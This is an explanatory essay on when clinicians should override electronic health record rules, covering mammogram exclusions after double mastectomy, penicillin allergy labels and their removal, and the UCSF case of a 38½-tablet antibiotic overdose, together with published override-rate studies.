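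The age ranges have not always matched either. NCQA's *Notification of Changes for HEDIS* lowered the starting age from 50 to 40 for the 2025 measurement year, a year before CMS125 changed. A 2026 flyer for clinicians from the insurer Humana still gives the range as 52 to 74. A clinic that deals with several payers may have to use more than one definition of when a woman is overdue for a mammogram.

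### What counts as proof of a double mastectomy

Besides entering one of the diagnosis codes already described, staff can record the operation in a structured surgical history, according to *CMS 125v14*, a guide from Sevocity, another record software company.

The code for a *history* of double mastectomy is useful because a doctor can enter it without having seen the surgical report. ONC Project Tracking System's *Changes to Breast Cancer Screening Measure (CMS125)* records an earlier proposal to add such a history to the exclusions. Of 31 participants, 12 supported the proposal and one opposed it. The tracking system is a federal website where clinics and software companies ask questions of the people who maintain the measures.

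One clinic asked on the ONC Project Tracking System whether a patient's own report of a mammogram is enough. According to *Breast Cancer Screening Patient reported results*, a self-reported mammogram counts in 2026 if it falls within the right period and someone enters it with an accepted code in a structured field "approved for entry by a physician". Nobody has to obtain the result. The quoted phrase could mean that a physician must approve each entry or only the use of the field.

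That answer concerns mammograms, but the same reasoning seems to cover mastectomies. ONC Project Tracking System's *PY 2023 eCQMs* applies the same conditions to self-reported "services" in general, and the older NCQA version explains how to record procedures that patients report. So if a woman tells a nurse that she has had both breasts removed, the nurse's entry apparently counts as valid proof.

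Insurers can be stricter because they usually see bills instead of the clinic's record. Health Plan of Nevada tells clinics to put the code for a double mastectomy on the bill for a new patient's first visit, or for any later visit if the history is already in the chart. Humana asks for at least the year of the surgery. Blue Shield of California asks clinics to send medical records when no claim shows the exclusion.

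CMS125 requires evidence about both breasts for an exemption but accepts a mammogram of one breast as a completed screening, even when the patient has two. After one clinic pointed this out, a reply in ONC Project Tracking System said that such patients should stay in the measure, and that so few women need one-sided mammograms after a mastectomy that counting them would hardly affect scores. The reply also said that NCQA would consider a change in a later version. The rule may be tolerable in an average over thousands of patients, but a reminder that copies it could leave a woman with an unexamined breast and no prompt to examine it.

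### Why payment keeps the reminder on

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses the HEDIS measure in its star ratings of private plans and pays bonuses to highly rated plans. The plans pass this pressure on to doctors. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Remind your eligible Medicare Advantage members to get mammograms every two years* (2017) tells doctors that ordering routine mammograms can help HEDIS scores, and recommends sending reminder cards to all eligible women.

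CMS125 affects clinics' pay in fewer cases in 2026 than it did before. Elation Health reports that the measure no longer counts in the traditional version of MIPS, Medicare's main scheme for adjusting doctors' pay by performance. According to Amazing Charts' *CMS125v14*, it is still used by accountable care organisations, which are groups of providers jointly responsible for the quality and cost of their patients' care.

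Where a clinic's score affects its income, only a mammogram or a coded exclusion improves the score. If a doctor could silence the reminder by clicking "not needed", an unscreened woman would still lower the score, and nobody would be prompted again to act. The clinic therefore has a reason to keep the reminder on until someone records a mammogram or an exclusion. This can work well for a woman who has had a double mastectomy, since coding her surgery stops the reminder and raises the score, but it works badly if the doctor who sees the reminder doesn't know which entry is required.

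The incentive to record a mastectomy can also come late. Many women have a mammogram shortly before the surgery, often the one that found the cancer. Suppose one of the 40 screened women in the example clinic then has both breasts removed. Coding her surgery removes her from both the numerator and the denominator, which lowers the score from 50 percent to 39 ÷ 79, or 49.4 percent. Recording the operation raises the clinic's score only once her old mammogram stops counting, and by then the details may be harder to find. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, a paper on quality scores in Japan, describes the same arithmetic. It adds that removing such patients gives no credit to a doctor who correctly saw that the standard care did not suit them.

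Payment also explains why payers want exemptions documented. If the example clinic persuades one more woman to have a mammogram, its score rises to 41 ÷ 80, or 51.3 percent. If it instead exempts an unscreened woman, its score rises to 40 ÷ 79, or 50.6 percent, which is about half the gain and takes only a few seconds. At a clinic that already scores 90 percent, the two gains are almost equal. Few clinics would invent a mastectomy, but a careless one could accept a doubtful entry without checking it carefully. In an ONC Project Tracking System answer about mastectomy codes, the measure's maintainers advise clinics that translate other codes into accepted ones to keep documentation in case of an audit.

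### Three meanings of "better evidence"

The claim that an override needs better evidence than the rule could refer to the form of the evidence, its source or its certainty.

If "better" means a stricter form, the claim is accurate for software that reads codes but not notes. But a code may be worse evidence that the surgery took place, because a nurse can enter it after the patient mentions an operation, whereas a note may contain a surgeon's own summary. The screening rule doesn't meet a high standard of evidence either, since nobody checked that the woman had breasts before the reminder appeared. Assuming so from her age and sex is sensible because it is true of nearly everyone on the list, but the assumption deserves little weight once somebody who knows the patient contradicts it.

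England requires both a clinician and a document to support an exemption, instead of relying on the patient's word. The United States is looser, and a patient's report seems to be enough once someone has coded it. A more official source is not always more reliable. A clinician reading an incomplete chart may not know that a woman has had both breasts removed, but she does. She is less likely to know how much tissue the surgeon left, so the surgical report is worth finding for that question.

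If an override needs stronger evidence than the screening rule, "stronger" most naturally means more certain. The override usually meets that test easily, because a confirmed double mastectomy is close to certain, while USPSTF has only moderate certainty about screening's average benefit. But comparing certainty settles very little, because the two kinds of evidence answer different questions. The trials test whether screening a large group of women prevents deaths, while the surgical report shows whether a particular woman has anything to screen. Even if a new trial proved beyond doubt that mammograms halve breast cancer deaths, she still would not need one, and her surgical report would not need to be any stronger.

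Comparing a doctor's evidence with the evidence for the rule makes sense when the doctor disputes the rule itself. For example, a doctor who believes that mammograms do not help women of 45 should have evidence about women of that age strong enough to challenge the Task Force's. If the patient has no breasts, the doctor accepts the rule and denies only that it applies to her. Some overrides fall between these cases, such as giving a patient with heart failure less fluid than the sepsis measure requires.

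### How certain a clinic should be

The case for strict proof is that a wrong exemption is hard to notice. A woman can complain about a needless reminder, but she may not realize that a reminder she should have had never came. If someone exempts her by mistake when she is 45, she could go without reminders for the remaining 29 years of recommended screening.

It is possible to work out how much certainty this justifies. Let *p* be the probability that the exemption is true, *H* the harm of a wrong exemption and *N* the harm of a needless reminder. If the clinic exempts the woman, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*, because harm occurs only if the exemption is wrong. If it keeps the reminder on, the expected harm is *p* × *N*. Exempting her is better when

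(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *N*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *N*).

Suppose a wrong exemption is 50 times as harmful as a needless reminder, so that *H* is 50 and *N* is 1. The clinic should then exempt her only if *p* is above 50 ÷ 51, or about 0.98. If staff review exemptions every year, a mistake lasts months instead of decades. If that cuts *H* to 5, the threshold falls to 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83, so the clinic can accept less proof at the start.

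These values are illustrative, and the real ones are open to argument. *N* has to include every repeat of the reminder over the period *H* covers, as well as the distress patients describe. With *H* at 50 and *N* at 5, the threshold is 0.91. Reminders have had modest results, so *H* may be smaller than it first appears. Many women would have a mammogram without a reminder, and others would ignore it. But a false mastectomy entry can do harm beyond stopping a reminder, because other clinicians will read it and may not ask about screening at all.

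The strength of the screening evidence matters through its effect on *H*. The more mammograms help, the more a woman loses if someone exempts her by mistake. A wrong exemption is probably worse at 62 than at 42, and worse still for a woman with one remaining breast and a history of cancer. The claim is therefore partly right, because a better-supported rule justifies more care over exemptions, but it doesn't follow that the proof of surgery must be stronger than the evidence for the rule.

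The formula also shows why a code alone, even in the correct form, may not be enough for a permanent exemption. In the previous section's hypothetical group of clinics, 105 of the 150 women who had had a double mastectomy had a usable code, and another 250 women had lost one breast. If staff had picked "both breasts" by mistake for 5 of those 250, then 110 women would have the code and it would be correct for 105 of them, or about 95 percent. That is above the 0.83 threshold for an exemption with a yearly check but below the 0.98 threshold for a permanent one.

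A clinic that is unsure can also check whether the exemption applies. If *p* is 0.9, *H* is 50 and *N* is 1, exempting the woman has an expected harm of 5 and keeping the reminder on has an expected harm of 0.9. A reliable check is worth making if its burden is less than 0.9 on the same scale. Her doctor can ask her or examine her briefly, after which *p* is close to 1. An insurer or a national programme never sees the patient, so it has a much better reason than her doctor to ask for documents.

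### How often doctors' exceptions are justified

Persell and colleagues measured how often physicians are right when they record an exception to a quality measure. At one US centre, they added a tool to the record software that let physicians enter a medical reason, or a reason given by the patient, for not following an alert. The tool covered 16 measures for coronary heart disease, heart failure, diabetes and preventive care. A panel of other physicians then reviewed the charts to judge whether each medical exception was appropriate.

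Physicians recorded 650 medical exceptions between February and September 2008, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. In 36 cases they had no medical reason for using the tool. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) reports that a panel judged 93.6 percent of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1 percent inappropriate and 3.3 percent uncertain.

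Preventive care had one of the best records, with 334 appropriate exceptions (99.4 percent) and 2 inappropriate ones. That rate is above even the 98 percent threshold, although with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 98 percent. The results do not list mastectomies separately, but those exceptions should be easier to get right than most. Diabetes was worse, with 10 inappropriate exceptions (10.8 percent) and 8 uncertain ones.

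In 78 of the 650 cases, the physician said the patient did not have the diagnosis that had triggered the alert. Cardiovascular Business reports that reviewers disagreed with 10.2 percent of exceptions and were unsure about 2.6 percent. Those percentages do not fit the overall results, but they match 8 and 2 out of these 78. If they refer to these cases, physicians who disputed the diagnosis were mistaken about one time in ten. Some checking seems reasonable when a doctor says a recorded diagnosis is wrong, but less necessary when the doctor can see the result of an operation.

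Reviewing every exception took a lot of time for the few changes in care it produced. After feedback, physicians changed the patient's care in 8 of the 19 cases where the exception was inappropriate and in 2 of 12 where it was uncertain. Each review took less than five minutes, but each change in care required 65 reviews, or up to five and a half hours of a reviewer's time. Persell and colleagues suggested dropping peer review for measures where inappropriate exceptions are rare, which would include preventive care. They also cautioned that the findings might differ where money is at stake. If a clinic's income depended on its score, its physicians would have a financial reason to record exceptions, which the physicians in this study did not have.

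## Penicillin allergy labels: entered on hearsay, removed by testing

A penicillin allergy label marks penicillin as unsafe for a patient in their medical record. A nurse can add one in seconds because the patient remembers hearing about a childhood rash, but removing it has traditionally required a specialist, a skin test and a supervised dose of penicillin. The mammogram reminder is also easier to add than to remove. Researchers have counted infections among people with penicillin labels, but nobody has shown that a needless mammogram reminder injures patients.

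### How a label enters the record

*Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors, nurses and medical assistants enter most allergy labels. The allergy list has fields for the reaction and its severity, but most record systems let staff leave them blank. In the studies the paper reviewed, 30 to 50 percent of labels lacked the details needed to judge how risky the drug would be. Many labels date from infancy. In one study of children, the median age at labelling was 1.3 years. An adult labelled that young can only repeat what a parent said.

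In *Opportunities for direct historical delabeling of penicillin allergy in hospitalized patients*, Arasaratnam, Vu and Alvarez (2026) studied 2,781 US veterans who had a penicillin allergy label and later received penicillin in hospital. In 2,748 cases, staff had marked the allergy as historical, which mostly meant that the patient had reported it. Someone had observed the reaction in only 33 cases. More than half of the entries had no specific reaction listed.

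A label can be wrong from the start, for example because a doctor mistook a viral rash for an allergic reaction or someone recorded a side effect, such as a headache, as an allergy. It can also go out of date. *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* (Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports that 80 percent of people with an immediate penicillin allergy no longer have it ten years later.

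About one patient in ten has a penicillin allergy label (published figures range from 5 to 16 percent). When allergists evaluate these patients, about 95 percent tolerate the drug. *Assessing delayed penicillin hypersensitivity using the PENFAST+ score* gives a higher estimate of true allergy, 10 to 15 percent. The figure presumably depends on which patients a clinic tests, but by either estimate most labels are wrong.

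### From one label to many alerts

Once the label is on the list, a rule checks every new prescription against it. Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, describe three kinds of match that trigger an alert. A definite match is the listed drug itself. A probable match is a drug from the same group, such as amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin label. A possible match is a drug from a related group, such as cephalexin, a cephalosporin. A penicillin label entered after a rash that may have come from a virus can therefore trigger warnings about two families of antibiotics for the rest of the patient's life.

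### What the label does to patients

Doctors who heed the alert prescribe something else, often an antibiotic that kills a wider range of bacteria. Blumenthal and colleagues examined whether labelled patients then develop more infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), which many common antibiotics cannot kill, and with *Clostridioides difficile*. *C. difficile* inflames the bowel, typically after antibiotics have disturbed the bacteria that normally live there.

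The researchers used UK general practice records from 1995 to 2015 to identify 64,141 adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy. They matched each with up to five people of the same sex and similar age who had recently taken penicillin without being labelled allergic. Nobody in either group had a previous record of MRSA or *C. difficile*. Follow-up lasted six years on average, and the analysis adjusted for factors including other illnesses, earlier antibiotic use and hospital admissions.

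| | Cases among 64,141 labelled | Cases among 237,258 unlabelled | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Extra cases per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 442 | 923 | 1.69 (1.51 to 1.90) | 49 |
| *C. difficile* | 442 | 1,246 | 1.26 (1.12 to 1.40) | 27 |

A hazard ratio of 1.69 means that labelled patients developed MRSA at 1.69 times the rate of unlabelled patients. The added risk for any one person is small, at about 3 extra cases of MRSA and 1.6 of *C. difficile* per 1,000 labelled people over six years. But a tenth of the population carries the label, so the total number of extra cases is large.

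Labelled patients received about four times as many courses of macrolides and clindamycin and about twice as many courses of fluoroquinolones. All of these drugs raised the risk of both MRSA and *C. difficile* infection. Blumenthal and colleagues estimated that the substitutes for penicillin and related antibiotics accounted for 55 percent of labelled patients' extra MRSA risk and 35 percent of their extra *C. difficile* risk.

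The remainder may come from hospital antibiotics, which the general practice records miss, or from differences between the groups that the adjustment did not capture. For example, labelled patients were twice as likely to have a recorded allergy to another antibiotic. The MRSA codes also covered people who carried the bacterium without being ill. The researchers compared people with and without labels, rather than people who kept a label and people who had one removed, so the study cannot show that removing a label prevents infections.

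*A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy* found a link between penicillin allergy labels and MRSA in 11 of the 13 studies that looked for one. *Penicillin allergy labels increase risks of MRSA colonization, surgical site infections* (Keum, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports links with infected surgical wounds and deaths as well as MRSA. Chance is unlikely to explain this much agreement, but observational studies can all share the same bias.

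### Clinicians pass the alert and leave the label

Topaz and colleagues analysed 611,192 of the most common drug allergy alerts for inpatients at two Boston hospitals. Clinicians overrode 83.3 percent of them in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013. Earlier studies at one of the hospitals had found override rates of about 50 percent in 1995 and 80 percent in 2002, so most of the rise happened before 2004.

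Most of the overrides may well have been right. In *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*, Slight, Beeler and colleagues checked the charts for 250 randomly chosen overrides from one of the same hospitals and 36 primary care practices. They judged more than 96 percent appropriate. A sample of 250 is too small to provide much evidence about rare, dangerous mistakes.

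Clinicians are more cautious with penicillin than with most drugs. In the primary care practices that Slight and colleagues studied, clinicians overrode 44.8 percent of penicillin alerts, compared with 77 percent of allergy alerts overall. This caution may be worse for patients. Some of the doctors who did not override will have deleted a false label, but most presumably prescribed another antibiotic, usually for someone who could have taken penicillin.

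Doctors who override an allergy alert seldom correct the record. The primary care alert in that study let clinicians declare that the patient did not have the allergy and discontinue the entry. They did this 1,418 times, but they overrode the alert 11,594 times, about eight times as often, on the grounds that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Leaving the entry in place is sometimes sensible, because a patient who tolerates one opioid may still react to another, and opioids produce a large share of these alerts. It makes less sense when a patient with a penicillin label has since taken amoxicillin without trouble.

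Several hospital doctors told Topaz and colleagues that they did not know their patients well enough to delete an allergy and thought the primary care doctor should do it. When the allergy stays in the record, the next clinician gets the same alert. Clinicians overrode 77.4 percent of first alerts and 89.7 percent of repeats. Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern with repeated reminders.

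Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, an average of 11 per patient. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of them. In 52 percent of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug since the allergy was recorded, yet clinicians gave "Allergy information not correct" as their reason in fewer than 1 percent of overrides.

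Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely suppress between 52 and 70 percent of these alerts. The upper figure seems too high, because it includes patients who received the drug only before they were labeled allergic, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that patients who received the drug tolerated it.

Arasaratnam and colleagues studied 2,781 veterans who received penicillin an average of 7.5 years after a penicillin allergy went on file. None had an adrenaline injection or a blood test for a severe allergic reaction within the next day, but nobody updated their labels. Over the following three years, 1,265 of them (45.5 percent) received antibiotics with a high risk of *C. difficile* during later hospital stays. Some probably needed those drugs regardless of the label, but the researchers did not read individual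 charts to check. The 2,781 were fewer than 1 percent of the 380,160 veterans with a penicillin label, although the search covered only doses given in hospital.

### What removal has traditionally required

In the standard test, an allergist pricks a little penicillin into the skin, injects a little more just below the surface and watches for a reaction. If none appears, the patient swallows a dose of penicillin or amoxicillin under observation. Blumenthal and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes under three hours and costs about $220. A negative result is correct more than 99 percent of the time. Fewer than 0.1 percent of labelled patients have the test.

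One reason these labels stay in the record is that skin testing needs specialist training, according to *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (2023). Another is that a doctor who sees the label has little reason to deal with it that day, because another drug is available and any harm from using it will probably appear later, when someone else is treating the patient. A hospital consultant interviewed for *Rationalizing antibiotic prescribing for bacterial pneumonia in patients with reported penicillin allergy* called referral to an allergy clinic best practice, but wondered how many colleagues would bother for a short course of antibiotics.

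### Attempts to lower the proof

PEN-FAST is a three-question score for finding adults who can skip the skin test. The questions are shown here with two invented patients. One had a rash as a small child and does not know whether anyone treated it, and the other needed treatment for hives last year.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Childhood rash | Hives last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the reaction within the past five years? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
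| Was it anaphylaxis, angioedema (deep swelling) or a severe skin reaction? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it need treatment, or is that unknown? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

A score below 3 counts as low risk. *Assessing delayed penicillin hypersensitivity* puts the chance of a positive allergy test at under 1 percent for a score of 0 and about 5 percent for a score of 1 or 2.

The score is not accurate enough to remove a label by itself. *Efficacy of the PEN-FAST score in a French cohort of patients* gives results for the original group of 622 patients, 58 of whom tested positive. The score's sensitivity was 71 percent, so about 17 of those 58 had low scores. About 457 people had low scores in total, so a low score was right 96 percent of the time. But 91 percent of the whole group had no allergy, so assuming nobody was allergic would have been right almost as often. In another group of 80 patients,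 a third of whom were allergic, a low score was right only 85 percent of the time.

PEN-FAST is more useful for deciding how to test someone. CIDRAP's *Trial supports use of direct oral challenge for penicillin allergy* describes the PALACE trial, which enrolled adults with scores below 3 in the United States, Canada and Australia. Investigators randomly assigned them to swallow a dose of penicillin immediately or to have a skin test first. The direct dose was non-inferior, meaning its results were not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and no serious adverse events occurred. Every patient still had to take penicillin under supervision before losing the label, so the trial supports omitting the skin test but not the supervised dose. The trial also concentrated on immediate reactions, although delayed rashes are the most common form of penicillin allergy.

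Some labels can be removed on the patient's history alone, without a test dose. Arasaratnam and colleagues list three grounds for doing so: the reaction was a side effect that did not involve the immune system, a relative had the allergy, not the patient, or the patient has safely taken the same penicillin since. They cite an Australian programme that removed 161 of 355 labels this way. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* lists smaller studies of this approach, which succeeded for 15 of 33 patients at one US hospital and all 21 at a British preoperative assessment clinic.

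In *PEN-DEL*, a 2026 study in ordinary care, staff assessed 87 older hospital patients, found 34 eligible and removed 24 labels, 10 based on the patient's history and 14 after a dose of amoxicillin. One patient developed an extensive itchy rash about a week later, and staff restored the label with a description of the reaction. The new label is better evidence than most penicillin labels because it records what happened and when.

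*Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care* describes two US clinics that sent messages to 1,284 patients with penicillin allergy labels. Only 110 (8.6 percent) had their labels removed. Of the 87 patients who completed a test, 84 tested negative, so the main obstacle was getting people to respond. Some of the patients whose labels were removed based on their history had already had allergy testing elsewhere, but nobody had updated their records.

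### Why removed labels come back

Staff do not always delete the label when a patient passes the test. Molloy and colleagues cite one study in which 28 percent of patients who had tolerated an oral dose kept their labels, and another in which 7 percent did. One team added a pop-up that appeared 24 hours after a test if nobody had changed the label, which raised the share of labels updated or removed from 51 to 67 percent.

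A deleted label can also return from another record. Suppose a hospital removes a woman's label, but her previous hospital still lists it. When the two systems exchange data, the software compares their allergy lists and flags the old entry as missing from the current hospital's list. A clinician who does not know about the test may accept it with a click, which looks like the safe choice. Molloy and colleagues report that 6.6 to 7.5 percent of patients get their labels back inappropriately, whether because of such exchanges, because a clinician reads old notes or because the patient mentions the allergy again.

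Part of the difficulty is that once an allergy is deleted, the record looks the same as if nobody had ever asked about it. A mastectomy code is easier to share because it states a fact about the patient. A dated entry saying that she tolerated amoxicillin would also state a fact about her, and Molloy and colleagues recommend recording the test result in the label itself. One hospital also warns anyone who tries to add back an allergy that a colleague has deleted.

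Patients may also still believe they are allergic after their label is removed. In *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2024) telephoned people from the PALACE trial six months after their labels had been removed. Of the 351 they reached, 23 (6.6 percent) still called themselves allergic and 34 (9.7 percent) were avoiding penicillin.

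Eighteen of those 23 reported an adverse event during or after the trial, so the group was not simply being stubborn. Eleven of the 351 patients (about 3 percent, although the paper prints 0.3) had an apparent immune reaction linked to a new course of penicillin more than five days after the test dose. None of these delayed reactions was severe. The researchers did not check medical records, so they could not tell how many labels had returned.

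### The reason for caution

Someone may have months or years to notice that a woman has wrongly stopped getting mammogram reminders, but a patient who wrongly loses a penicillin allergy label could die soon after the next dose. The cause would be anaphylaxis, a reaction in which the circulation can collapse. Slight and colleagues cite an estimate that penicillin causes 500 to 1,000 such deaths a year in the United States. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice* reports interviews with staff at British practices. A pharmacist said that a patient's death from a penicillin reaction more than 20 years earlier still affected the practice. A general practitioner worried about treating a reaction "in the community with no backup".

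This justifies asking for more proof to remove a label than to add one. The evidence behind the label doesn't justify it, because that evidence is often just a story from childhood. As with the mammogram exemption, the certainty required depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, and keeping a false label does more harm than a needless reminder.

For low-risk patients, the risks of testing and of keeping the label can be roughly compared. *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* reports severe reactions in 0.06 percent of 26,595 patients who took test doses from allergists, or 0.6 per 1,000. If the substitute antibiotics cause the share of infections that Blumenthal and colleagues attribute to them, keeping the label leads to about 1.6 cases of MRSA and 0.6 of *C. difficile* per 1,000 people over six years. These figures suggest that keeping the label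 is less safe than it appears, but they don't establish which risk is worse, because the outcomes differ in severity and the infection estimate rests on observational data. A severe reaction to a test dose also happens in front of staff who are ready to treat it, which is the best argument for keeping the supervised dose even when the skin test can be skipped. Patients with a history of severe reactions still need the full procedure.

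False labels also put patients with real allergies at risk by adding to alert fatigue. In Slight and colleagues' hospital, clinicians overrode 70.9 percent of the alerts that mentioned anaphylaxis. *Study*, a trade-press article in Fierce Healthcare, describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics, a different family from penicillin. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. They overlooked an alert for a new allergy among them and kept giving him a drug he should not have had. The article reports that the confusion contributed to his decline, and he later died.

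## Drug warnings and the antibiotic overdose at a San Francisco hospital

In 2013, staff at a children's hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, and he had a seizure. The doctor who ordered the drug and the pharmacist who approved it had each clicked past an alert about the dose. Clinicians are usually right to dismiss penicillin alerts, but these two were wrong to dismiss the dose alerts.

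The hospital belongs to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Robert Wachter was chief of hospital medicine. He interviewed people involved in the case and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around it. Most published accounts draw on the book or on his talks, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. They also differ on small details. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, gives the boy's age as 12, and GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports 39 tablets, presumably by rounding up.

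### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had NEMO deficiency, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble, and he was in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day to prevent infections.

Doctors often calculate children's doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, because an amount that suits a teenager could poison a toddler. In *A Weighty Mistake*, Bokser (2013) discusses errors in weight-based dosing and warns that ordering by computer can make staff complacent about checking doses.

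The order screen at UCSF accepted either a total dose in milligrams or a dose per kilogram. The doctor, a resident still in training, first entered a correct dose per kilogram. The calculated amount did not match a whole tablet, so the pharmacist followed hospital policy and asked her to re-enter the order as 160 mg, the strength of one tablet. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the software kept whichever unit the user had last chosen. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram.

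The published figures imply that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, which gives

160 mg per kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets.

The dose he needed was about 4 mg per kilogram.

A pop-up warned the doctor of an overdose, and she clicked through it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet. The pharmacist also received a warning and dismissed it. Seegert reports that the software did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so nothing about the pop-up suggested it deserved more attention than usual.

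A pharmacy robot packed the tablets in bar-coded wrappers, so nobody counted them out by hand and had a chance to notice the quantity. The nurse who received them was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first packet instead, and the scanner confirmed an order for 39 tablets. GBH reports that she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he was not suspicious, and he swallowed them all.

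Hours later he became anxious and slightly confused, with tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a grand mal seizure, in which the whole body convulses, and stopped breathing. He went to intensive care and eventually recovered.

### Trusting the scanner and ignoring the alerts

A bar-code scan compares the packet and the patient's wristband with the order. It can detect that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug or walked into the wrong room, but not that the order itself is wrong. The nurse wanted to know whether 39 tablets were safe, and the scan could only confirm that somebody had ordered them. The alerts, by contrast, compared the order with a normal dose, and they were correct.

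Wachter told GBH that people defer to computers because they are used to the computer being right. This fits the nurse, who had learned from experience to trust the scanner. The doctor and the pharmacist had learned to distrust the alerts, and in this case both habits led to mistakes.

The doctor's and pharmacist's overrides fail the proposed standard that an override must rest on better evidence than the rule it overrides. They would fail even a far lower standard, since neither had any reason to think this boy needed 38 times the usual amount. But the standard could do harm if staff applied it to every challenge to the computer. The nurse had only a feeling that 39 tablets were a lot, while a doctor's order, a pharmacist's approval and a scan all supported the dose. If she had needed better evidence than that to stop, she would have been right to carry on. A doubt should be enough to justify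 a phone call, which delays a routine antibiotic by a few minutes. Seegert reports that Wachter wants hospitals to let anyone "stop the line" without fear of blame.

Wachter argues that on a paper prescription, the doctor would simply have written the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. Still, in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and recalls prescriptions that nobody could read. The wider evidence partly supports him. According to PSNet, ordering by computer greatly reduces prescribing errors, largely through standard doses, decision support and legible orders, but alerts are only modestly effective.

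### Override rates for drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of how often clinicians override drug alerts and whether the overrides are appropriate. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judged whether an override was appropriate by comparing the clinician's stated reason with the patient's chart and with guidelines.

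The table gives the lowest and highest results from individual studies. The review's abstract gives slightly different limits for some types of alert.

| Alert about | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 46 to 91% | 83 to 100% |
| A duplicate drug | 29 to 96% | 82 to 98% |
| The dose | 82 to 97% | 44 to 89% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 56 to 96% | 0 to 84% |
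| Poor kidney function | 74 to 97% | 12 to 88% |
| A drug that is risky in old age | 2 to 87% | 14 to 57% |

Clinicians who override allergy and duplicate alerts are usually right. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies so widely that it reflects differences between the studies more than differences between clinicians. The lowest figure, zero, comes from an intensive care study that, to judge from its title, covered only overrides for which the clinician had called the warning inaccurate. Two other studies, by overlapping teams, both examined outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. One judged 68.2 percent of interaction overrides appropriate and the other 12 percent. The doctors can hardly have differed that much, so the gap presumably comes from the criteria used to judge whether an override was appropriate.

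Reviewers within a study agreed, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. This shows they applied their criteria consistently, but reviewers can also agree on criteria that are too strict or too lax.

The two most common reasons clinicians gave for these overrides were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. For example, a doctor may know that two heart drugs, digoxin and verapamil, interact, but prescribe both because the patient needs them and plan blood tests to keep the digoxin level safe. The override is correct if somebody does the tests. Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that clinicians had done the monitoring, and an override rate includes these overrides whether or not they did.

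### Why an override rate says so little

Suppose 100 alerts appear and 5 of them matter, meaning the patient would be better off if the doctor changed the order. One doctor reads every alert, follows the 5 that matter and 5 others that look doubtful, and overrides 90. A second doctor also overrides 90, but she clicks by reflex and follows 10 at random. A third follows every alert.

| | Reads each alert | Clicks by reflex | Follows every alert |
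|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Important alerts missed | 0 | 4.5 on average | 0 |
| Orders changed for no benefit | 5 | 9.5 on average | 95 |
| Overrides that were right | 100% | 95% on average | none made |

The first two doctors have the same override rate, but the first is safe and the second misses nearly everything that matters. The second doctor, who overrides alerts by reflex, would override all five important ones in about 58 percent of such runs. The third doctor has a perfect score if a low override rate is good, but 95 patients may end up with a worse drug than the one they needed, as many people wrongly labeled allergic to penicillin do.

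The bottom row is less obvious. A reviewer who checked the reflex clicker's overrides would find 95 percent of them appropriate, because 95 percent of the alerts were unimportant. So when Slight and colleagues judged more than 96 percent of allergy overrides appropriate, the result was reassuring about patient safety but weak evidence that the doctors had read the alerts. To tell the doctors apart, a reviewer would have to find the alerts that mattered and count how many the doctors followed. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to examine accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

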